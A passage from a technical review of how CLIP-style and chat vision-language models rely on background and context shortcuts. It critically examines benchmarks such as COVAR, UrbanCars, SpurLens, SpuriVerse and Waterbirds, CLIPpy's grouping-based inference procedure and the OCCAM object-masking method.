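COVAR also includes 11 further versions of each edited image, which change the object's size, the viewpoint or the orientation, among other things, bringing the total to 396,000 images. Extending the scene so that the object looks smaller increased background-driven errors the most. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, accuracy fell to 25.0% and the background-driven share of errors rose to 33.9%, so background-driven errors affected about a quarter of the images. A new viewpoint lowered accuracy almost as much, to 26.1%, but the background-driven share of errors was only 16.8%.

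The earlier patch-averaging example would predict this effect of size, since a smaller object covers fewer patches and the background covers more. CounterAnimal includes only photographs in which the animal fills most of the picture, so it may understate how much CLIP relies on the background when the animal is small or far away.

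## Surveys of shortcut reliance across released models

Hundreds of vision-language models are publicly available, and running the same test on many of them can show which kinds tend to resist misleading cues. Finding out why is harder, because released models usually differ in several ways at once. Sarridis and colleagues ran the largest such survey, which covered 194 dual encoders from the OpenCLIP collection. The models have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and were trained on 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs.

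The survey tests every model zero-shot on three datasets. ImageNet measures ordinary recognition. In CelebA, the task is to tell blonde hair from other hair in photographs of celebrities. The misleading cue is gender, because few of the blonde celebrities are men. UrbanCars consists of composite images in which the scene and a second object may each mismatch the type of car. For CelebA and UrbanCars, the score is worst-group accuracy.

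For UrbanCars, Sarridis and colleagues used sentences that name car types, such as "a photo of a sedan car". The types were compact, sports and sedan for the urban class, and truck, jeep and pickup for the country class. They avoided the words "urban" and "country" because these could match the scenery.

CelebA is of little use for judging whether grouping image regions improves robustness. The hair and the features that indicate gender belong to the same person, so separating the person from the background would leave the spurious cue in place.

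### Model size

The table gives the rank correlation between each of three model properties and the models' scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the property and the score put the models in the same order, and 0 would mean no relation.

| Property | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
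| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Larger models are usually better at ordinary recognition, but size seems not to matter on UrbanCars. That result depends partly on the class descriptions. When Sarridis and colleagues averaged 80 sentence templates instead of using one, the correlation between size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19. A correlation of 0.19 is still weak, but with 194 independent models it would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

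The survey also compared models that differ only in size, with the same family, training data, patch size and resolution. Over 26 such pairs, the larger model was on average 2.6 points better on ImageNet and 4.2 points worse on UrbanCars. The average drop on UrbanCars came from the nine pairs in the SigLIP and SigLIP 2 families, where the larger model was 14.9 points worse on average. In the other 17 pairs, it was 1.5 points better on average. The survey is therefore weak evidence that scaling in general makes models less robust.

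Scores also vary widely within a single series. Four CLIP models of increasing size, all trained on LAION-2B, score 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4% on UrbanCars. Each group has only 125 images, so sampling error can be about 9 points either way, but that does not explain the 24-point drop between the first two models. The class descriptions may be the cause if they bias some models towards one type of car, as in the earlier Waterbirds example. Domain gaps would help distinguish this bias from reliance on the cues, but the survey reports only worst-group accuracy for each model.

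Breaking the results down by type of conflict is more useful for judging grouping. The correlation between model size and accuracy is 0.52 when the background and the second object both fit the car, and 0.49 when only the background clashes. It falls to 0.25 when only the second object clashes and to 0.16 when both clash. Larger models therefore keep most of their advantage when the background (a street or field) is wrong, but lose much of it when the second object (a cow or traffic light) is wrong.

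Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models use context more, which helps only when the context agrees with the label. Grouping would help with the second object only if the model also selected the car's region.

### Training data and patch size

The amount of training data predicts UrbanCars scores better than model size does. Sarridis and colleagues also attribute higher scores to careful data selection. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection of about 2 billion pairs, average 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for models trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B.

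They attribute this difference to curation alone, but other averages in the survey suggest otherwise. DFNDR-2B is filtered, but it also contains synthetic captions and the outputs of other models. Models trained on DFN-2B, which has the filtering without these additions, average 62.8%, about the same as those trained on the loosely filtered LAION-2B (62.2%).

CommonPool and DataComp allow a more direct comparison because they are unfiltered and filtered versions of the same web data. At a scale of 1 billion pairs, models trained on the filtered data are much more accurate on ImageNet (77.3% against 54.0%), but both groups of models average 62.0% on UrbanCars. The groups contain different architectures, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. On CounterAnimal, a model trained on DataComp had the smallest gap of the CLIP models compared earlier, so the benefit of filtering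 may depend on the cue.

Smaller patches could make it easier to separate an object from its surroundings, because less of the image falls into patches that contain both. In seven matched pairs, models with 32-pixel patches scored an average of 6.8 points lower on UrbanCars than models with 16-pixel patches. The whole difference comes from three pairs trained on 400 million images, in which the models with larger patches scored 14.4, 16.8 and 21.6 points lower. In the four pairs trained on a billion or more images, the models with larger patches scored 1.3 points higher on average. Smaller patches may therefore matter mainly when training data is limited, though seven pairs are too few to establish this.

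### SigLIP and SigLIP 2

SigLIP 2 is trained with patch-level losses that the original SigLIP lacks, and it segments images better. If better patch tokens reduced reliance on context, SigLIP 2 should also do better on UrbanCars.

Among the survey's strongest models overall, the opposite seems true. The largest SigLIP 2 model scores 73.6% at 384 pixels, while one SigLIP model scores 86.4% at the same resolution. But the SigLIP 2 model is also larger and uses 16-pixel patches instead of 14-pixel ones. Sarridis and colleagues list the web collection WebLI as training data for both families, but SigLIP 2 used a more multilingual mixture of it.

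The survey also contains four closer pairs, with the same model size, patch size and resolution:

| Model size and resolution | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/16, 256 pixels | 61.6% | 82.4% | +20.8 |
| B/16, 384 pixels | 67.2% | 78.4% | +11.2 |
| L/16, 256 pixels | 36.8% | 34.4% | −2.4 |
| L/16, 384 pixels | 56.8% | 38.4% | −18.4 |

SigLIP 2 is better in the smaller size (B) and about the same or worse in the larger one (L). On average, it is 2.8 points better. Sampling error for one pair is about 11 or 12 points, so the largest gain and the largest loss are both probably real. On ImageNet, SigLIP 2 is better in all four pairs, by 1.1 to 3.5 points.

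With both models at the SO400M size and 384-pixel resolution, SigLIP scores 86.4% with 14-pixel patches and SigLIP 2 scores 48.8% with 16-pixel patches. The 2-pixel difference in patch size is unlikely to account for the 37.6-point gap, since doubling the patch size never lowered the score by more than 21.6 points in the matched comparisons.

The patch losses therefore have no consistent benefit on UrbanCars, which agrees with the earlier comparison of the two families on COVAR. Even a consistent benefit would not have shown that the patch losses caused it, because SigLIP 2's training differed in other ways too.

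### Unexpected cues inside CLIP

Benchmarks such as UrbanCars test only the cues that their designers chose. *From What to How* describes a way to search CLIP for others. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites CLIP's final class token $z$ as a sum of learned components:

$$z \approx b + \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Each $v_j$ is a fixed direction that tends to correspond to some visual pattern, and $a_j$ is the strength of that pattern in the image. The autoencoder has 30,000 components, of which at most 64 are active for any image. If $s$ is the similarity between the image and a class name, the contribution of component $j$ is approximately

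$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_j}$$

This estimates how far the similarity would fall if the component were set to zero. The search for failures then has three steps:

1. For each ImageNet class, record how much every component usually contributes in pictures of that class.
2. Find pictures of other things that nevertheless match the class name strongly.
3. Flag any component whose contribution there is more than three standard deviations above its usual level, and inspect it by hand.

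The search found more than 220 failure cases of four kinds: ambiguous words such as "crane", compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", writing in the image, and spurious visual correlations. Grouping might help with the visual correlations, and perhaps with writing if the model could separate the text from the object and ignore the text. It would not help with ambiguous words, because even a perfect outline of a construction crane does not show that "crane" was supposed to mean the bird.

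Larger CLIP models did better in this audit, but not on UrbanCars. One reason may be that the audit measured the probability that a true picture of a class matches the class name better than a misleading picture does. This probability doesn't depend on where the boundary between two classes lies, so descriptions that favour one class can't distort it. The audit also covered only four model sizes.

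*From What to How* describes a new shortcut learned by a linear classifier that was trained to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, using embeddings from a medical version of CLIP. The classifier treated redness as evidence against melanoma. Adding red colouring to the images lowered its accuracy from 80.5% to 59.9% for melanomas and raised it from 68.1% to 82.8% for other lesions.

### Chat models and missing objects

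A chat model that accepts images passes many visual tokens to a language model, instead of pooling them into one embedding. In principle, the language model could use the tokens from the bird and ignore those from the water.

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chat models rely on shortcuts in ordinary photographs. For each type of object, the researchers used GPT-4 to list 32 things that often appear near it, then filtered the list with further questions. An object detector ranked photographs by how clearly each of these cues was visible. The researchers then asked each chat model whether the object was in the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs. For each object and model, they reported the cue that made the largest difference.

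The table gives the share of "yes" answers on COCO. A "yes" is correct in the first two columns of results and a hallucination in the last two.

| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, without cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
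| LLaVA 1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

For LLaVA, for example, the strongest cue for a bird was a feeder, which led the model to report birds that weren't there.

Picking the cue with the largest gap exaggerates the effect on recognition. To estimate by how much, Hosseini and colleagues ranked the photographs at random 16 times and kept the largest gap, which averaged 8.4 to 10.6 points on COCO for the four models they checked. The gaps with real cues were 14.8 to 20.4 points, so roughly half of each could come from selection. On Hard ImageNet, Qwen2-VL's gap of 5.9 points was barely above the 5.3 points from random rankings. The hallucination results are more convincing, since a cue made false reports about 5 to 23 times as common.

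Context also matters when the model receives no pixels from the object. Hosseini and colleagues deleted the patches covering an object before three of the models processed the image, so its pixels could not affect other tokens. On COCO, the models still reported the object in 35% to 40% of images with a strong cue and 15% to 16% of those without one. These rates are much higher than for ordinary photographs without the object, perhaps because the missing patches make the input unusual or reveal the object's shape.

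Some of the reliance may come from the image encoder. Linear classifiers trained on average patch tokens from Qwen2-VL's encoder also recognised objects less often without the usual cues, with an average gap of 8.2 points in one setting. Across the 15 classes, the classifiers' gaps had a rank correlation of 0.48 with those of the full model. But the melanoma case shows that such a classifier can learn its own shortcut, so the gap does not prove that the chat model gets its shortcut from the encoder.

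Hosseini and colleagues also tested three open chat models on Waterbirds. They asked each model whether an image contained a waterbird, which they defined with a list of birds such as gulls and pelicans.

| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird over water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94.6% | 81.4% | 64.0% | 96.0% |
| Llama | 94.3% | 79.9% | 39.0% | 70.9% |
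| LLaVA | 59.3% | 13.2% | 77.4% | 99.8% |

All three models have large domain gaps, from 13 to 46 points. LLaVA tends to answer "no", which raises its score on landbirds but gives it a very low score on waterbirds on land. Passing separate visual tokens to the language model is evidently not enough to stop the background from affecting the answer.

Changing the instructions made little difference in the photograph tests. The gaps remained even when Hosseini and colleagues named the strongest cue and told the models that this cue did not show whether the object was there.

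### Shortcuts collected from a model's errors

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for spurious correlations in a model's mistakes instead of starting from a list of cues. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then flagged 1,717 of these errors as possibly due to spurious correlations, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them.

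To check each explanation, the researchers generated ten images with the suspected cue and ten without it. They kept a case if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three chat models by 30 points or more. This left 124 types of spurious correlation, each with one original image and ten generated images that contain the cue.

None of the 15 chat models tested did better than chance (40.7%) on the original images. Two open models tied for the best score, 37.9%, and the best closed model scored 37.1%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64.0% and 85.5%. Scores below chance suggest that the cue draws models towards a particular wrong answer.

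The test consists of GPT-4o's errors, so these scores do not measure how often chat models rely on shortcuts. GPT-4o's score of 15.3% is low by design, and models that make similar errors will also score low. The 124 confirmed cases make up about 0.2% of the questions GPT-4o answered. The true share is probably higher, since the filters were strict and covered only GPT-4o's mistakes.

The most conspicuous thing in the picture misled the model in 37.1% of the cases, and an object that often accompanies the wrong answer misled it in another 33.1%. For example, a model may say that someone holding ski poles is skiing when the person is walking. Few of the cases resemble a landbird over water. As with the cow in UrbanCars, the difficulty is choosing the right region.

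Training can change this behaviour. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated images covering some types of correlation and tested it on types absent from the training data. Accuracy on the original images rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%.

The paper concludes that models learn to avoid shortcuts in general, and that shortcuts help with ordinary questions. But because the tempting answer was wrong in every training example, the model may have learned to avoid obvious answers, which would also raise its score on the new shortcut questions and lower it on ordinary ones. Adding ordinary questions to the training set gave a compromise, with 64.8% on the shortcut questions and 74.5% on ordinary ones.

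### Chat models in 2026

Newer chat models still rely on context. In the *SpurLens* table, Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, does better than Qwen2-VL on COCO but worse on 100 ImageNet classes, where it reported an absent object in 18.8% of images with a strong cue, compared with 12.1% for Qwen2-VL. Hosseini and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results because the chosen cues differ from model to model.

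*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* reports worst-group accuracy for yes-or-no questions about objects, with groups defined by whether the object and a typical cue are present. Before any correction, Qwen3.5-9B scored 47.5% in its worst group and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 46.3%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. The older LLaVA 1.6 scored 32.0%.

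These figures may make the newer models look worse than they are. The same paper reports that Qwen3-VL was only 79.1% accurate on the easiest version of POPE, a standard test of whether a model can tell if an object is present in an image. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same model scored 98.0 out of 100 on 50 POPE questions, measured by F1, which penalizes both missed objects and false reports.

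Li and colleagues then kept the 50 images but asked about objects that did not fit the scene, or missing objects that would have fitted. Qwen3-VL's score fell to 58.3, and GPT-5's fell from 100 to 60.8. They argue that visual difficulty cannot explain the drop because the images are the same, but the new questions concern different objects, which may be smaller or harder to see. On their full benchmark of 2,000 questions, which also concentrates on smaller objects, GPT-5 scored 78.6 and Qwen3-VL scored 79.6.

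*CounterCount* (2026) tests whether models count what is in an image or answer from memory. Across 16 models, average accuracy was 91.6% when an object had the usual number of some feature and 49.5% when the image was altered to make that number unusual. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on the usual images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 97.5%. Isolating the object from its background would not remove this shortcut, because the misleading expectation is about the object itself.

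## The direct test of a grouping-trained model on Waterbirds

Ranasinghe and colleagues tested CLIPpy, their grouping-trained model, on Waterbirds in what appears to be the only published test of this kind. CLIPpy lost at most 4.1 points of accuracy when the background did not match the bird, while the CLIP model they trained for comparison lost more than 32. But they used an unusual method to predict each image's label, and the two models differ in more than grouping.

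### Accuracy in the four groups

CLIPpy and the comparison model (the "baseline" below) both seem to have been trained on CC-12M, which has 12 million image-caption pairs. Ranasinghe and colleagues tested them zero-shot at 448 × 448 pixels. An appendix to the published paper adds results for OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs.

| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on land | Landbird over water |
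|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline CLIP | 80.2% | 48.1% | 71.7% | 38.8% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 88.3% | 70.1% | 99.1% | 90.5% |
| CLIPpy | 76.9% | 74.9% | 84.1% | 80.0% |

These accuracies give the following summary scores. The average counts the four groups equally.

| Model | Domain gap, waterbirds | Domain gap, landbirds | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline CLIP | 32.1 | 32.9 | 38.8% | 59.7% |
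| OpenAI's CLIP | 18.2 | 8.6 | 70.1% | 87.0% |
| CLIPpy | 2.0 | 4.1 | 74.9% | 79.0% |

CLIPpy has the smallest accuracy gaps and the highest worst-group accuracy, but OpenAI's CLIP is 8 points more accurate on average across the four groups and better in three of them. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds in the test set, so counting every image equally widens CLIP's lead to about 11 points (91.3% against 80.7%). CLIPpy's 4.8-point lead in the worst group is about as large as the sampling error.

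A model can have small gaps because the background has little effect on it or because it recognises the birds so well that the background rarely matters. A rough calculation can separate the two. Suppose a model answers "landbird" when some score is above zero, and scores within each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The baseline labels 71.7% of landbirds on land correctly, so their average score must be about 0.57. It labels 38.8% of landbirds over water correctly, which puts their average at about −0.28. The change of background has therefore moved the score by roughly 0.9. The same calculation for all the groups gives these averages:

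| Model | Effect of changing the bird | Effect of changing the background |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline CLIP | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| CLIPpy | 1.6 | 0.1 |

By this estimate, the background affects OpenAI's CLIP as much as it affects the baseline, and OpenAI's model has smaller gaps only because it is far better at telling the birds apart. In CLIPpy, the background has little effect and the bird has a substantial one, so its small gaps do not come from ignoring the whole image. The estimate assumes a normal distribution, but CLIPpy clearly does best by this measure.

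Ranasinghe and colleagues also compare CLIPpy with the best methods that train on Waterbirds itself, which they say have gaps of 4 to 8 points. They take this range partly from private correspondence and partly from the paper that introduced JTT ("just train twice"), a method that trains a second model with extra weight on the first model's errors. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) lists JTT's accuracy as 93.3% on average and 86.7% in the worst group, which is 11.8 points above CLIPpy's worst group. The accuracies are not directly comparable, because JTT learned from labelled Waterbirds images and CLIPpy did not, but they show that a model can match a supervised method's gap and still be less accurate in the worst group.

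### How Ranasinghe and colleagues obtained the labels

Most zero-shot tests, such as that of Zaazou and Thomas, compare one embedding of the whole image with each class description. Ranasinghe and colleagues instead used what a workshop version of their paper calls a "specialized inference procedure", which works on separate locations:

1. Embed a list of names for each of three categories: waterbird, landbird and background. The bird lists contain species names (43 for waterbirds and over 150 for landbirds), and the background list contains only the word "background". Average the results within each category.
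2. Compare the token at every location with the three categories, and give the location the label that matches best.
3. Discard all locations labelled "background".
4. For locations labelled "waterbird", take the similarity to the waterbird category, and for those labelled "landbird", the similarity to the landbird category.
5. Give the image the label of whichever bird category has the closer match.

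In symbols, let $t_W$, $t_L$ and $t_B$ be the averaged embeddings of the three categories and $z_n$ the token at location $n$. The locations that vote for category $c$ are

$$R_c = \{\,n : \cos(z_n,t_c) \ge \cos(z_n,t_k)\ \text{for every } k \in \{W,L,B\}\,\}$$

and the predicted label is the bird category $c$ whose locations $R_c$ lie closest to $t_c$.

An invented example shows how much this procedure can matter. The image is of a landbird over water, and each row gives one location's similarity to the three categories.

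| Location | Landbird | Waterbird | Background | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird's body | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.20 | landbird |
| Bird's feet | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.21 | waterbird |
| Water near the bird | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.24 | background |
| Open water | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.25 | background |

The procedure discards the two water locations and compares 0.30 for "landbird" with 0.25 for "waterbird", so the label is right. Averaging over all four locations gives 0.21 for "landbird" and 0.23 for "waterbird", so the label is wrong. The tokens are identical in both cases, so a model can pass this test even if the background would still mislead it when it labels images in the usual way.

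The procedure performs region selection, one of the three conditions for grouping to help. CLIPpy's results show that its tokens are good enough for this selection to work on Waterbirds, despite any context leakage. The results do not show whether the pooled embedding, which CLIPpy uses to classify ImageNet images, relies less on the background. With maximum pooling, water in the background can still contribute to that embedding.

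Ranasinghe and colleagues also do not say whether they use the highest similarity or the average when several locations have the same label. Suppose two landbird locations have similarities of 0.30 and 0.20, and the only waterbird location has 0.26. Using the highest similarity gives "landbird", but using the average gives "waterbird", because the landbird average is 0.25. They do not say what label an image gets if every location matches "background" best. If such images count as errors, some of the baseline's errors may not come from confusing the two kinds of bird.

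### The choice of names

Ranasinghe and colleagues say that accuracy and robustness both "vary substantially" with the names in the three lists. They report results for only one set of names, which they say had little tuning, so the variation between sets could be larger or smaller than the difference between the models.

Names that favoured one kind of bird would not alone explain CLIPpy's result. That bias would tend to raise the accuracy of one class and lower that of the other, but CLIPpy's accuracy is between 74.9% and 84.1% in all four groups. The word "background" is more likely to be a problem because the procedure uses it to choose which locations to discard. Adding the scenery terms from the VOC segmentation tests, such as "water" and "grass", might remove more of the scenery for both CLIPpy and the baseline.

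The lists also conflict with the dataset's labels. The landbird list includes the three land species that Waterbirds wrongly counts as waterbirds, so a model that identified every species correctly would score only about 93% on waterbirds. If all three models share the lists, this limit applies to each of them. The OpenAI model's 88.3% for waterbirds on water is close to that limit.

### Why the procedure may handicap the baseline

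Ranasinghe and colleagues applied the same procedure to the baseline, but reading labels from patch tokens favors CLIPpy, whose training aligned those tokens with language. The baseline's training compares only the class token with the captions, so nothing requires its final patch tokens to match words.

*Explore the Potential of CLIP for Training-Free Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2024) describes another problem with CLIP's patch tokens. A few "global patches" receive high attention from every location, and the class token gathers image information mainly through them. This may help the class token by filtering out redundant detail, but it makes the tokens of different locations more alike and weakens their link to local content. In the example above, such a model might give a water location a score of 0.31 for the waterbird names and a lower score for "background", so the procedure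 would keep that location and answer "waterbird".

The handicap could therefore widen the baseline's gap as well as lower its accuracy. Meaningless tokens alone would not widen the gap, because accuracy would be low on both backgrounds. But the baseline's gaps exceed 32 points, so its tokens do carry information about the scene, which the procedure may fail to discard.

OpenAI's CLIP also uses a class token, yet it labelled 99.1% of landbirds on land correctly. The appendix does not specify whether Ranasinghe and colleagues tested it with the location-based procedure or the ordinary one. If they used the location-based procedure, a class-token model can do well on it, and the baseline's weakness must have another cause, such as its much smaller training set. If they used the ordinary procedure, CLIP's scores are not directly comparable with CLIPpy's.

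Testing each model with both procedures would resolve much of this, but the accuracies of CLIPpy and the baseline with their ordinary image embeddings are missing. If the baseline's gap shrank considerably when it used its own class token, the published comparison would overstate the benefit of grouping.

Image resolution is a smaller concern. The early version of the paper, *Perceptual Grouping in Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues, 2022), reports that CLIPpy's gap for landbirds stayed near 4 points across a broad range of resolutions. It does not show how the baseline's gap changes with resolution, and the baseline may perform less well on images larger than most of those it was trained on.

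### Pooling and starting weights

CLIPpy also differs from the baseline in its pooling and in the starting weights of both encoders. Ranasinghe and colleagues varied these separately when they measured segmentation and ImageNet accuracy, but not when they tested on Waterbirds. Any of these differences could have made CLIPpy less sensitive to the background.

Ghosal and colleagues showed with vision transformers that pretraining can greatly change an image encoder's robustness without any change to its architecture. Their models were classifiers trained on Waterbirds, so the result may not carry over to zero-shot models, but it makes CLIPpy's DINO weights a serious alternative explanation.

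The text encoder may matter just as much. The test uses names such as "Parakeet Auklet" and "Pomarine Jaeger", which are probably rare in 12 million web captions. CLIPpy's text encoder starts from Sentence-T5, which was already trained on 2 billion question-answer pairs that may have included many of these names. In one comparison, starting from Sentence-T5 instead of random weights raised CLIPpy's ImageNet accuracy from 34.1% to 42.3%. If the baseline's text encoder represents bird species poorly, the bird will have only a weak effect on the baseline's score and the background will decide many labels, regardless of the image encoder. The small bird effect calculated for the baseline, 0.5, is consistent with this.

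It is unclear which weights the baseline started from. The paper's list of differences between the models gives random initial weights for both of the baseline's encoders. But the baseline has the same ImageNet accuracy as the pooling comparison's class-token model, which started from DINO and Sentence-T5 weights.

| Model trained on CC-12M | Stated starting weights | ImageNet accuracy | VOC mIoU | VOC region overlap |
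|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline CLIP | Random | 46.0% | 17.5% | 37.3% |
| Class token, from the pooling comparison | DINO and Sentence-T5 | 46.0% | 4.0% | 40.4% |
| Maximum pooling | Random | 25.6% | 23.5% | 43.1% |

An accuracy of 46.0% looks too high for a model that started from random weights, since the maximum-pooling model reached only 25.6% that way. With pretrained weights, the class token was just 3.7 points better than maximum pooling. But the two class-token models have quite different segmentation scores, so they are probably not the same model. Perhaps the baseline started from random weights and the paper lists its ImageNet score incorrectly, or perhaps it started from pretrained weights and its segmentation scores come from a different procedure or training run.

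If the baseline started from DINO and Sentence-T5, pooling is the main difference between the models, and the Waterbirds result is fairly good evidence about pooling. If it started from random weights, CLIPpy had the benefit of two pretrained encoders, and the comparison cannot separate that benefit from the effect of grouping.

### Replications and related tests

Ranasinghe and colleagues posted the final version of their paper in August 2023, and no independent replication of the Waterbirds result seems to have appeared by late 2026. An unofficial public implementation of CLIPpy, trained on a smaller scale, came close to the published segmentation score on VOC, which gives that result some support. Its Waterbirds evaluation is still marked "TBA".

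There appears to be no published test on Waterbirds of GroupViT, which would be an obvious second case because it groups patches by a different mechanism. The COVAR benchmark of Agarwal and colleagues covers 18 CLIP and SigLIP models, but not GroupViT or CLIPpy. The closest model to these in the recent surveys is SigLIP 2, whose training includes losses on patches, and it showed no consistent advantage over the original SigLIP.

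The nearest newer result on Waterbirds concerns SAM 3, a large model that segments whatever a phrase names. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, used it as a zero-shot classifier:

| Model | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 31.5% | 60.0% |
| SAM 3 | 38.0% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.6% | 86.5% |

SAM 3 separates objects from their surroundings far better than CLIP does, yet its worst-group accuracy is only 6.5 points higher. A model that can outline a bird evidently can't always label it correctly. SAM 3 may be relying on the water, or it may simply be poor at telling the two kinds of bird apart. The result doesn't show which, and SAM 3's domain gaps can't be calculated without the accuracies of all four groups. SAM 3 also did worse than CLIP at naming dog breeds on Spawrious, which fits the second explanation.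 Qwen3-VL, a chat model, did best, but it was instructed to ignore the background, and its performance dropped significantly without that instruction.

### An experiment that would isolate grouping

A decisive experiment would compare models that differ in one respect at a time. Three kinds of pooling (class token, average and maximum), two sets of starting weights for the image encoder (random and DINO) and two for the text encoder (random and Sentence-T5) give twelve combinations. All twelve should use the same training captions, resolution and token sub-sampling. Ranasinghe and colleagues trained at least six of them on CC-12M for their segmentation tests, so testing those six on Waterbirds would have taken little extra work.

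Each model should then label the test images both from its pooled embedding and from separate locations. To avoid handicapping the class-token models, the location-based test could use the change to CLIP's last layer by Zhou and colleagues, which makes its patch tokens easier to match with words. The possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation for CLIPpy's small gaps | Expected result |
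|---|---|
| Training with maximum pooling makes the image embedding less sensitive to the background | Small gaps with the pooled embedding too, for either set of starting weights |
| Discarding background locations protects the label | Small gaps only with the location-based procedure, including for class-token models with usable patch tokens |
| Pretrained encoders cope better with unusual backgrounds | Small gaps for models that start from DINO or Sentence-T5, whatever their pooling |

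More than one explanation may be partly right, in which case the twelve models would also show how the effects combine.

Small gaps with maximum pooling would not prove that grouping is responsible, because maximum pooling also removes the advantage water gets from its larger area. One check would be to compare models with the same pooling but different segmentation quality, controlling for how well they recognise birds. Another would be to keep the same number of locations in each image but choose them at random. If random locations gave equally small gaps and equally high accuracy, the model's grouping could not be the cause of the small gaps.

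The test images also need some changes. Some Waterbirds backgrounds already contain birds, which a location-based procedure could mistake for the pasted bird. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) describes a regenerated version that leaves out such backgrounds. Each group of waterbirds has 642 images, so CLIPpy's 2.0-point gap between them has a sampling error of about 5 points either way. Placing every test bird on both land and water would double the size of every group and allow a direct comparison of the same bird on both backgrounds. Correcting the three mislabelled species would remove the conflict with the lists of names.

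Finally, the experiment should use several sets of names, chosen before anyone sees the results, and train each model more than once. When Roder and Schweighofer trained an ordinary classifier on Waterbirds five times, its worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Variation of that size could hide or reverse CLIPpy's lead over OpenAI's CLIP in the worst group, though not its 36-point lead over the baseline.

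## Experiments that isolate the object before classifying it

CLIPpy's small gaps on Waterbirds could come from grouping, pretraining or the way Ranasinghe and colleagues obtained its predicted labels. Rubinstein and colleagues tested isolation more directly by cutting the bird out of each photograph and giving only the bird to an ordinary CLIP model, ViT-L/14. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 83.6% to 96.0% when they used the true label to help choose which region to keep, but only to 86.8% when they did not.

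### How OCCAM works

Their procedure, OCCAM (Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks), involves no training of CLIP:

1. A separate model divides the image into regions and gives each one a mask.
2. A filter drops masks that cover less than 0.1% of the image, masks in more than 30 disconnected pieces, and masks that include at least six of eight points on the image's border (the corners and the midpoints of the sides).
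3. For each remaining mask, OCCAM paints everything outside it grey, crops the image to a square around the region and resizes the square to the original size.
4. CLIP encodes each of these new images separately.
5. A scoring rule picks the region most likely to be the object.
6. CLIP labels the image from that region alone.

This is early masking, so the water cannot affect the bird's tokens. The border filter also does some of the region selection. Open water behind a bird usually reaches most of the border, so the filter removes it before any scoring, and the bird is scored only against smaller regions such as a rock or a strip of beach. The filter would also remove a bird that filled the frame.

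Cropping enlarges the object as well as removing its surroundings, and the larger size may help by itself. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) compared two kinds of crop with an ImageNet classifier. On CounterAnimal's hard photographs, cropping to a detected object raised accuracy by 6.0 points, and cropping to the centre of the image raised it by 5.1. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, the object crop gained 19.6 points and the centre crop 3.4. Most of the benefit of cropping can therefore come from enlarging the object on one test set and from locating it on another.

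### Masks from a segmentation model and from slots

Rubinstein and colleagues took masks from HQES, a segmentation model trained on about 151,000 images to outline objects of any kind, and from FT-Dinosaur, which learns to separate objects without example masks.

FT-Dinosaur belongs to *object-centric learning*, which trains a model to hold a separate vector, or *slot*, for each object. Most such models use slot attention, which *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) describes as a competition between slots for the features of an image. If $s_i$ is the vector of slot $i$ and $z_n$ the feature at location $n$, the slot's share of that location is

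$$a_{in} = \frac{\exp(W_q s_i\cdot W_k z_n/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(W_q s_j\cdot W_k z_n/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $W_q$ and $W_k$ are learned matrices and $d$ is the length of the vectors being compared. The shares at each location add up to 1, so a slot can gain a location only if the others lose it. Each slot then updates its vector with the features it has won, and the competition repeats for a few rounds. GroupViT's patches choose between group tokens in a similar way, but GroupViT learns from captions. FT-Dinosaur learns by using its slots to reconstruct the features of a DINO model.

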